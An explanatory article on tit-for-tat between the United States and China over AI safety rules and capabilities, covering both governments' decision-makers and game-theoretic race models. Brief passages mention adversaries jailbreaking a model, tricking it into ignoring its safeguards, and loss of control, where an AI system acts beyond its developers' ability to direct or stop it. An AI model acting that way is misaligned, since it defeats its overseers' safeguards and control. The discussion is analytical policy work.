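# Tit-for-tat between the United States and China in AI safety rules and AI capabilities

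## The moves, the actors and the meaning of tit-for-tat

The United States and China build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and officials and companies in each country closely watch what the other builds and how it regulates. Tit-for-tat means answering a rival's last move in kind, restraint with restraint and escalation with escalation. In AI, the moves are changes to safety rules and changes to capabilities.

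A capability move raises a country's own AI power or lowers its rival's. A company makes one when it trains a frontier model, one of the most capable models at the time. A government makes one when it imposes export controls (legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad) to keep advanced chips from the rival. A safety move is a law, test, standard, pledge or technical safeguard meant to reduce the risks of AI. Those risks include misuse, such as using AI to help with hacking or biological weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developers and users can no longer direct or stop.

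Some steps belong to both kinds. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export rules to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies and officials on both sides, the worry was that foreign adversaries would "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The ban kept a dangerous tool from adversaries, but it also denied Chinese users a powerful model, and an official in Beijing has little reason to care which effect Washington intended.

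### Arms races and security dilemmas

Picture two neighbours on a quiet street. After a burglary nearby, one of them fixes a camera above the garage, and the camera happens to take in the other's front door. The other neighbour can't tell what the camera is for, feels watched, and puts one up too. This is a security dilemma: steps that one side takes to be safe make the other feel less safe, though neither means any harm. If both go on adding cameras, each largely because the other did, they are in an arms race. And if one of them turns a camera away and the other does the same the next morning, that is tit-for-tat, running downwards this time. The same habit of copying can drive the number of cameras up or bring it down, depending on who does what first. (Game theory gives the habit an exact form.)

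By definition, countries in an arms race build up at least partly in response to each other. Two countries can both invest heavily in AI because their companies expect profit or their ministries want growth, and each would have spent much the same if the other didn't exist. That isn't an arms race, so rising investment in both countries is weak evidence of one.

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, and Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is most severe when defensive weapons can't be told apart from offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending. AI seems to meet the first condition, because a model that finds software flaws for the owner to fix will find the same flaws for an intruder. It is less clear whether attackers also have the advantage in AI-assisted hacking, and the American government now tests new models partly to find out.

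Even safety work can set off the dilemma. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess a model's safety properly without access to it, but the Asia Society study notes that this easily sounds in Washington like a request for sensitive American technology. American companies let their own government test their models, which can reinforce the belief in Beijing that those companies are becoming part of the US national-security state.

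Some scholars of international relations do not accept that fear is the problem. They hold that a state can never be sure of another's intentions and will therefore take any advantage it can get, whatever the technology. If they are right, a country that slows down for safety should expect its rival to use the time to catch up. Jervis's view implies instead that a step back can calm the other side, at least when that side can see that the step is real.

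### Four possible answers

A country facing a rival's move can speed up or loosen its own rules, or it can tighten them. With two kinds of move to answer, that gives four combinations:

| | The answer is to speed up or loosen rules | The answer is to tighten rules |
|---|---|---|
| The rival makes a capability move | Chinese developers advance; Washington, anxious about its lead, asks companies for 30 days of early access to new models instead of 90 | A Chinese company releases a model that is very good at hacking; Washington makes security tests compulsory for American models of that strength |
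| The rival makes a safety move | American regulators hold a model back for tests; Chinese companies use the months to catch up | The United States sets up an AI safety institute; Chinese research bodies form a network to serve as its counterpart |

The top left and bottom right cells are tit-for-tat, because the response copies the move. In the bottom left, one side exploits the other's restraint. Copying alone would never produce the top right, where a rival's advance makes a danger so vivid that a government restrains its own companies.

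The top right and bottom left examples are invented. The other two are real steps, but they may not have been responses to the rival. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports the change from 90 days to about a month. The Chinese network is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its members unveiled in February 2025 around an international AI summit in Paris, after the United States had founded its own institute. The Asia Society study does not describe the association as a reply to the Americans, and the two bodies are only loosely alike. The American institute is a government body that tests models, while the association is a group of existing institutions, some of which test models.

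### Who decides in the United States

"Washington" and "Beijing" are shorthand, since no single office in either capital makes all the moves. The Asia Society study finds an "expertise-authority gap" on both sides, where the people who know how to test a frontier model are mostly not the people with power over it.

In the United States the White House sets the direction. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary process in which security agencies measure the hacking ability of advanced models against a classified benchmark, and developers may hand over a new model up to 30 days before release. Since October a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has coordinated federal policy. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces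 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the task force's members. The 2026 plan for AI talks with China grew out of trade negotiations that Bessent led.

In the name "Super Intelligence Force", as elsewhere in American government documents, "super intelligence" means AI of any capability. Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers normally keep that term for a hypothetical system that outdoes the best human minds. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI".

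It is hard to tell how voluntary the American arrangements are. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It also says that a Senate bill requiring government approval before a release would, in effect, write the administration's current practice into law. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the White House finalized its framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This secrecy also hinders tit-for-tat, since Chinese officials can hardly match a safety move whose contents they can't read.

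Congress could settle such questions with a binding national law but has not done so. Three bills on frontier AI were pending in early December 2026. All would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. States therefore still make their own AI laws. Their legislators answer to local voters and don't conduct foreign policy, so a state AI law is harder to interpret as a reply to Beijing than a presidential order is.

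The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls, so it makes the decisions that affect Chinese companies most directly. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models. By late October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that the center built with the company Scale AI to measure how much a model helps a user with knowledge that could be used for good or harm.

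The center has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it examine theirs. But it cannot stop a release, and its position within the government is insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because of earlier work for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its test results. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories also test models. Since 2024 they have checked, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear weapons.

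The companies choose what to train and, at least formally, when to release it. In late September their executives came to the White House, and Trump announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. According to Fortune, the industry would in effect police itself under the accord.

### Who decides in China

China's top decision-makers sit in the Communist Party, above the ministries. Xi Jinping has divided AI among several senior leaders and put none of them in charge of all of it. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the internet regulator and the security apparatus. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, oversees economic planning and science. He Lifeng, another vice premier, handles trade negotiations with the United States. Below them, in the Asia Society study's account, the main bodies divide the work like this:

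- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, data and algorithms. Its registration system is the main hurdle that a generative AI service has to clear, and developers of large language models must go through a security assessment.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, steers investment, data centers and chips. It can step in above other ministries in sensitive cases.
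- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and one of its vice ministers has sometimes represented China at international AI safety meetings.
- The Ministry of State Security watches for intelligence and state-security risks, while the Ministry of Public Security deals with cybercrime and the protection of networks.
- The Ministry of Commerce runs China's own export controls. The Foreign Ministry speaks for the country in AI talks, but it has no power to direct the others.

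The military monitors commercial AI through a separate chain of command. None of these bodies specializes in testing frontier models for extreme risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version a national standards committee published in September 2025, is the closest thing to an official list of such risks. It covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few other institutes have begun to build skill in evaluation, but they lack the corresponding authority.

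Chinese companies need the regulator's clearance to offer a chatbot to the public, a stricter requirement than American companies have faced, but the state does not fully control them. Large technology firms reportedly resisted when officials tried to inventory the data they hold. And a Chinese company that releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may be responding to another Chinese company rather than to the United States.

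### When is a step a reaction?

So many people on each side make decisions for so many reasons that almost any step can look like a response to the rival. Four checks help separate real reactions from coincidences, though each has a weakness.

1. The step came after the rival's move. This is the easiest to establish, but governments also act on forecasts, so a step taken to forestall a move that everyone sees coming will fail the check even though the rival caused it.
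2. The people who took the step gave the rival's move as their reason. Talk is cheap here. "China will overtake us" is a handy argument for an American company that dislikes regulation anyway, and an official who borrows a good rule from a rival may prefer to keep quiet about where it came from.
3. The size of the step fits the size of the move. A response out of all proportion suggests that the rival served as a pretext.
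4. Domestic causes do not explain the step better. The second neighbour may have bought the camera because of the burglary. This is the hardest check, because it takes a guess at what would have happened with no rival in the picture.

The June executive order gives mixed results. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reports that Trump called off an earlier signing on May 21, saying that he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed a version that asked for about a month of early access, down from 90 days in a previous draft. The shorter period does well on the stated-reason check. It does badly on timing, and its size can't be compared with anything, because the remark refers to a lead rather than to a particular Chinese step.

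Domestic causes are also strong. In the purpose clause of its order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House attributes American leadership partly to its refusal to stifle companies with "overly burdensome regulation". A government can hold that view even without a rival. Many people in the industry also disliked the idea of classified tests.

It is unclear which column of the table the order belongs in. It is looser than the earlier draft, but it restricts companies that had been nearly free to do as they liked, and Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it as a tightening. Both readings are probably right about different things. Worry about AI-assisted hacking explains why there was an order at all, and worry about the American lead helps explain why it asked for so little.

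## Repeated games and reaction equations

Two classic theories describe what pure reaction between rivals would look like, which helps in judging whether one country's step was a reaction to the other's. Game theory treats the rivals as players who repeatedly choose between restraint and escalation, each thinking about what the other will do next. The equations of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who studied the causes of war, leave out this thinking ahead. In them, each country builds up arms faster when its rival has more, and more slowly when its own costs become a burden.

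### The prisoner's dilemma, played more than once

In a prisoner's dilemma each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose that cooperating means holding a powerful AI model back until it has passed safety tests, and defecting means releasing it at once. With the payoffs that researchers usually choose, the game looks like this:

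| | China cooperates | China defects |
|---|---|---|
| The United States cooperates | 3 each | United States 0, China 5 |
| The United States defects | United States 5, China 0 | 1 each |

The numbers are conventional and don't measure anything about AI. If China cooperates, the United States gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If China defects, the United States gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each country therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

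That analysis covers a single game. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. (Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists.) When the game is repeated, players can base each move on earlier ones, which makes tit-for-tat possible. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move.

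The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in a computer tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He asked for programs, mostly from experts in game theory, and received 14. Each one played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, got the highest average score.

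Axelrod then held a second tournament with 63 entries. This time the players didn't know how long a match would last, so no program could plan to defect on the final move. Entrants could study the first tournament's results and try to beat tit-for-tat, but it won again.

Tit-for-tat had the highest average score without ever outscoring an opponent in a match. Because it cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move, it either ties or loses by 5 points, the gap from one round in which it cooperates and its opponent defects. It came first because it scored well with the many programs that would cooperate, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

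Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to work on modern computers and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, a more elaborate variant of tit-for-tat, won 31 percent, so the original tournament might have had a different winner with other random numbers. Many entrants had written their programs to get along with tit-for-tat, and the average program cooperated three quarters of the time. When Knight and colleagues added 209 strategies from later research, no original entry finished higher than sixteenth, and machine-trained strategies took most of the top places.

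So copying does well among players who mostly reciprocate. Tournaments cannot establish whether the American and Chinese governments are such players; that requires evidence from the historical record.

### How likely the next round must be

Tit-for-tat deters cheating only if cheating can be punished in a later round. Let w be the probability that another round follows the current one, and suppose the United States knows that China plays tit-for-tat.

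The United States could defect once and then go back to cooperating. It would get 5 in this round instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round, if there is one, China would copy the defection while the United States cooperated, so the United States would get 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. After that everything would be as before. Cheating once therefore doesn't pay as long as

3w ≥ 2, or w ≥ 2/3.

It could also defect in every round. That would bring 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w), compared with 3/(1 − w) for steady cooperation. Cooperation does at least as well when w is one half or more. The single betrayal is harder to deter, so the threshold for deterring both is two thirds. More elaborate cheating gains nothing extra, because a tit-for-tat player responds only to the previous move.

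A two-thirds chance of another round isn't very demanding. It means the players expect about three rounds in all, whereas Axelrod's second tournament assumed a chance above 99 percent. But the threshold rises quickly with the payoff for exploiting a cooperative rival. If that payoff goes from 5 to 5.5, w has to be at least five sixths. At 6, no chance of another round is high enough.

The threshold doesn't show that cooperation will happen, because neither country has a reason to change strategy alone, whether both play tit-for-tat or both always defect. The calculation also assumes that each country cares about its own payoff, not its lead. For a country that counts only the difference between the two scores, mutual restraint and mutual defection are both worth 0 and exploiting the rival is worth 5, so defecting is the better choice however long the game lasts. Scholars who expect states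 to take any advantage they can get are in effect describing that game.

### One misread move

Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. In this example both countries follow it, but in round 2 Chinese analysts mistake an American internal test for a secret release:

| Round | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | cooperates, but China sees a defection | cooperates |
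| 3 | cooperates | defects |
| 4 | defects | cooperates |
| 5 | cooperates | defects |
| 6 | defects | cooperates |

The two sides take turns retaliating from then on, and each believes the other started it. Both average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake may end the feud or turn it into constant mutual defection. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the two sides spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection in the long run. They then average 2.25 points a round, the same as if each chose its moves by tossing a coin.

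Knight and colleagues also reran the second tournament with a 1 percent chance that any move would flip. The average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program, which can break out of alternating retaliation, came tenth. The test is a little unfair, since the entrants had no reason to prepare for errors.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, discuss three remedies:

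- **Generosity.** The player lets some defections pass. If it forgives each one with probability g, a single betrayal doesn't pay as long as 3w(1 − g) ≥ 2. In a very long game it can therefore forgive up to a third of defections without inviting abuse. At that rate a feud like the one in the table ends after two more retaliations on average.
- **Contrition.** A player that has defected by mistake accepts the punishment and doesn't hit back. This helps when the offender knows about the offence, say after an official approved an export by accident. It wouldn't help in the table, where the United States did nothing wrong.
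- **Pavlov.** The player repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Two such players recover from a mistaken defection within two rounds, but against a steady defector the rule cooperates every other round and gets nothing for it.

Some generosity looks wise for governments that can't observe each other's actions clearly. But the limit of one third depends on the payoffs and on w, and governments know neither.

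### When the obstacle is doubt

Swapping two of the payoffs, so that mutual cooperation brings 5 and exploiting the other player brings 3, turns the game into a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate if sure that the other will. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

Let p be the probability that the rival cooperates. In the stag hunt, cooperating then brings 5p on average and defecting brings 3p + (1 − p), so cooperation is the better choice when p is above one third. A player who defects in this game does so because it doubts the rival will cooperate, and good evidence of the rival's intentions can remove that doubt. Such evidence doesn't help in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a player does better by defecting at every value of p, even when it is certain that the rival will cooperate.

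The United States and China may be playing a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of scenarios for testing how language models act in such games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. For the same paper, a language model matched a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games, and each risk that involved several actors fitted three of them on average. The model was sorting written descriptions, so the result reveals little about what leaders want, but the ambiguity seems real. A leader who thinks the winner of the race will gain a lasting advantage faces a prisoner's dilemma. One who thinks an uncontrolled system would hurt everybody, including the country that built it, is closer to a stag hunt. The two leaders may see the game differently, and either may be wrong about how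 the other sees it.

Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the original payoffs apply, each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, and each country chooses once between tit-for-tat and constant defection. Over the whole game, two tit-for-tat players expect 30 points each, while a constant defector expects 14 against tit-for-tat. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat earns 9 points and defection earns 10. So each country does best by matching the other's rule. Choosing tit-for-tat risks 1 point for a chance to gain 16, which is worthwhile even if there is only a 6 percent chance that the rival will choose it too.

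### Osgood's graduated steps

Tit-for-tat starts with cooperation, but real rivals usually have a history. Two countries that are already defecting will keep defecting if each only copies the other. The psychologist Charles Osgood worked on this problem during the Cold War. In October 1961 he told a student meeting that the great powers were geared to respond to each other, and that this gave grounds for hope (The Harvard Crimson, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, 1961). If they responded to every military build-up, they might also respond to restraint.

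Osgood called his plan Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement and invites the other to respond. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country's security. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can carry more risk. The steps should also vary in kind. President Kennedy knew Osgood's book when he made his overture to the Soviet Union in 1963.

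One cooperative gesture is not enough to end mutual defection in this game. Suppose both countries are defecting and China plays tit-for-tat. If the United States cooperates once, it gets 0 points instead of 1. China copies that cooperation in the next round, but if the United States goes back to copying China's last defection in that same round, the two countries then take turns defecting. To avoid this, the United States has to cooperate twice in a row. After that, both get 3 points a round, which soon makes up for the lost point. Against a rival who never reciprocates, each further gesture loses another point, which is why the advice is to start small.

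Steps that a country can take back are harder to find in AI. A government can end a one-month delay in releasing a model, but it can't recover the month. It also can't withdraw a safety method after publishing it, though a rival's use of the method may not harm the publisher. If a step is very small, the other side may not notice it or may dismiss it as propaganda.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson thought that people in an arms race follow "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical". He described the result with two equations, given here in the notation of Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*:

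dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constants g and h stand for hostility, though they can cover anything else that drives a country to arm regardless of the rival's level.

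The equations separate a country's reaction to its rival from other causes. If the first country did not react (k = 0), it would settle at a level of g/a. The difference between that level and its actual level is due to the rival.

To find where both countries stop building, set both speeds to zero. That gives ax = ky + g and by = lx + h, and solving the pair gives

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

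The build-up settles only if ab > kl, meaning that the restraining effect of cost (ab) outweighs mutual reaction (kl). To see why, suppose the second country adds one unit of arms. The first will eventually add k/a units in reply, and the second will then add (k/a)(l/b) units of its own. If this product is below 1, each round of additions is smaller than the last and the build-up levels off, but if it is above 1, each round is larger and the build-up continues without limit.

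In this example, two identical countries start with no arms and have g = h = 10. In the stable case, the reaction coefficients are 1 and the cost coefficients are 2, so ab = 4 and kl = 1. In the unstable case, the coefficients are swapped, so ab = 1 and kl = 4.

| Year | Arms of each country, stable case | Arms of each country, unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
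| 3 | 9.5 | 190.9 |
| Later | approaches 10 | grows without limit |

In the stable case, each country would have settled at 5 without reacting to its rival, so half of its final level of 10 is reaction. If g then rises from 10 to 16 in the first country for purely domestic reasons, that country's level rises from 10 to 14 and its rival's from 10 to 12. The rival's increase is entirely a reaction. Three quarters of the first country's increase is domestic, and the other quarter comes from the rival's response. Increases in the same episode can therefore have different causes in each country, and a mix of causes in one of them.

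An unstable pair of countries can also disarm. If goodwill replaces hostility in the unstable case, so that g and h are −10, the balance point is 10. Two countries that start at 11 each will pass 30 within about three years. If they start at 9 each, they will disarm completely in a little over two years. Osgood's steps could achieve most in this case, because a small reduction that takes both countries below the balance point turns the arms race into disarmament.

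Faria and Martynyuk study a version in which countries respond to arms levels after a delay, and find that a stable pair becomes unstable once the delay passes a critical length. For identical countries that length is π/(2(a + k)), or about six months in the stable case above. With a longer delay, the two countries take turns overshooting, and the gap between them swings wider each time. An earlier calculation by W. W. Hill had put the limit three times too high.

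The paper concludes that slow decisions can destroy a peace that both sides want, but this is a broader claim than the mathematics supports. In its model, each country responds late both to its own costs and to its rival. If each country responded to its own costs immediately and only its view of the rival were out of date, ab > kl would guarantee stability however long the delay. In this model, late intelligence about the rival therefore does less harm than a government's inability to stop spending once it becomes harmful.

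### An illustration with safety rules

The same equations can describe safety rules if x and y stand for how strict the rules are. The cost coefficients then represent pressure from companies to loosen the rules, and g and h represent domestic demand for safety. The reaction coefficient is positive if a country tightens its rules when the rival is strict, and negative if it loosens them to exploit the rival's caution. The illustration below uses invented numbers, with cost coefficients of 2, domestic demand of 10 in both countries, and reaction coefficients of 1, 0 or −1.

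| How the countries react | Strictness in country A | Strictness in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reacts | 5 | 5 |
| Both copy | 10 | 10 |
| Both exploit | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| A copies and B exploits | 6 | 2 |

All four cases settle, and the sign of the reaction makes a threefold difference to the outcome. But the last row is suspicious because Country A ends up stricter than it would have been alone, even though its rival has hardly any rules. This happens because a country in Richardson's equations responds to its rival's level, and even a low level adds to Country A's strictness.

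A more natural assumption is that governments respond to the gap, and loosen their rules when the rival is less strict. In the equations, k(y − x) then replaces ky, with the same change for the other country. If B's domestic demand is only 4, A would settle at 5 and B at 2 without any reaction, but they settle at 4.25 and 2.75 with it. The reaction loosens A's rules and tightens B's, so a race to the bottom and a race to the top happen at once. Neither version lets a country trade safety against speed, which requires a model with an explicit safety choice.

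### Where AI strains the assumptions

Both theories assume that the contest goes on. Some people expect AI to end it, because a country whose systems speed up their own improvement might gain a lead that the other could never close. If both countries knew which round would be the last, tit-for-tat would unravel. Neither could be punished for defecting in the last round, so both would defect in it. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the end date is uncertain, cooperation can survive under the standard payoffs as long as the chance that the present round is the last stays below one third. But a decisive lead would be worth much more than the standard payoff of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and a larger temptation lowers that limit. Cooperation could also break down if a government wrongly believed the last round was near,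 because it would act on that belief.

Slow detection makes this worse. A round lasts as long as a country needs to notice a move and answer it. Suppose each year has a 20 percent chance that one side wins for good. Rivals who take a year to answer have an 80 percent chance of another round, which is above the two thirds needed for deterrence. If they take two years, the chance falls to 64 percent and the threat of retaliation no longer deters.

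Some defections may go undetected. If the rival detects a betrayal with probability d, the condition for restraint becomes 3wd(1 − g) ≥ 2. This condition can fail even at values that seem reasonable. With a 90 percent chance of another round (w), an 80 percent chance of detection (d) and one defection in ten forgiven (g), the left side is 1.94, so defecting is the better choice. Generosity, the remedy for misread moves, therefore further weakens a deterrent already weakened by poor detection. Better verification, meaning ways to check a commitment without relying on the other side's word, helps with both misread moves and undetected defections.

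Finally, these models treat countries as the players, but companies build most of the AI. If a Chinese company releases a model to beat a domestic competitor and Washington retaliates against Beijing, Washington has made the mistake shown in the table of misread moves. In Richardson's terms, competition among a country's own companies belongs in g. An analyst who puts it in k will see an arms race when each country's AI industry may be growing independently of the other's.

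Companies also make it easier for a government to retaliate against escalation than to reciprocate restraint. A government can impose an export ban on its own authority, but to match the other country's restraint it has to get several competing companies to slow down together, and each of them is in a prisoner's dilemma with the others.

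## Models of a race in which safety costs time

In the games described so far, a country either cooperates or defects. Economists and political scientists have built other models in which each racer decides how much safety to give up for speed. In these models, careful work takes time, the first to finish wins a prize, and carelessness can lead to disaster. Many of the models are about teams, labs or firms, though some of the researchers think the results may also apply to the United States and China. They solve the models for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no racer would gain by changing only its own choice.

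### Racing to the precipice

Later work on AI races often starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

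A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose the United States and China are the only two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. (This is less odd than it sounds, because a developer can know its own resources well without knowing how hard the problem is.) Both choose the same s. If the United States now reduces its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

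- Its chance of winning rises by ε. A win is worth s, the probability that the AI works, so it gains sε.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/2.

A country gains by cutting safety as long as s is above 1/2. Both countries therefore settle at s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

Now suppose both countries can see both capabilities, say 0.8 for the United States and 0.5 for China. If the United States chooses a safety level of 0.3, China can overtake it only by dropping all precautions, which guarantees a disaster and gains China nothing. If the United States chose a higher level, China could win while keeping some precautions. The leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than its lead, which here makes the chance of disaster 70 percent. The lead between two random capabilities averages one third, so the average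 risk is 67 percent.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a technology that rewards skill over corner-cutting. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams are ignorant of capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, take a milder view of openness, finding that public knowledge is usually less risky than each state knowing only its own strength. In their model, states that learn a rival's capability race less hard if the gap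 is wide and drop their precautions if it is narrow. The second and third rows of the table show that the comparison between public and private knowledge can go either way.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. A team can't see a rival slow down and then slow down in response, so tit-for-tat is impossible, and knowing about the rival can't support cooperation.

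### When safer technology leads to more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how risk compensation could arise between two states that compete to deploy a dangerous technology. Risk compensation means taking more risk when better protected, as drivers with better brakes may do by following the car in front more closely.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may rise a level by chance after each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. The payoff is 0 for winning and −e for losing, where e is enmity, and a disaster gives both states −1. Enmity is below 1 here, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

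In the low-enmity example (e = 0.3), one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Suppose that deploying the most powerful version carries a 25 percent risk of disaster per attempt. Both states then wait, at least in the safest equilibrium, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. The overall chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 percent. If researchers reduce the powerful version's risk to 15 percent per attempt, both states immediately deploy the best version they have, and the overall chance of disaster rises to 16 percent. Even if researchers reduced the risk per attempt to 6 percent, the overall chance would be about 6 percent, still higher than before the improvement.

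A partly successful safety technique can therefore be worse than none, but only if states were being cautious without it and abandon that caution once they have it. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying the most powerful version, so making it safer only reduces the danger. An American lab deciding whether to share a safety method with Chinese developers would need to know which case applies.

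In the same model, a laggard with little chance of winning gives up and waits. But if it has a decent chance with the technology it already has, and hates the thought of losing, it will gamble. The leader may then take more risks too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Such a laggard becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. An American policy that widens the gap could therefore make Chinese developers more or less reckless, depending on where China stands. Stafford and colleagues would rather reduce enmity, which never raises the risk in their model. In *The IAEA Solution*, which uses a related model, Stafford and Trager (2022) find that rivals can sometimes keep a pact without outside enforcement. The laggard agrees to stay away from one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

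### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

One might expect a racer to be careful if a disaster would ruin it too. The recent models disagree about this, and a small game shows why. Two equal countries can each race or pause. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of a disaster that costs both countries C, and a country that races always beats one that pauses. If both do the same, each has an even chance of winning. The American payoffs are:

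| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| The United States races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If China races, the United States does 0.425 better by racing than by pausing. The disaster is equally likely either way, so the size of the loss C from a disaster doesn't affect the comparison. If China pauses, a disaster can happen only if the United States races, and pausing is the better choice once C exceeds 2.33. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 2.33 and a stag hunt when C is above it.

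Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a much richer model of the situation in the right-hand column. Two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all human cognitive work. The first to succeed takes nearly everything, while a failure ruins both. The shared cost of failure drops out of each player's decision, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". This creates a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it makes the expected outcome worse without changing the players' decisions.

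Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain. The model's two remedies are to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage to both players and to give the loser a share of the prize. Neither would be easy between two governments, because no court could make the United States or China pay.

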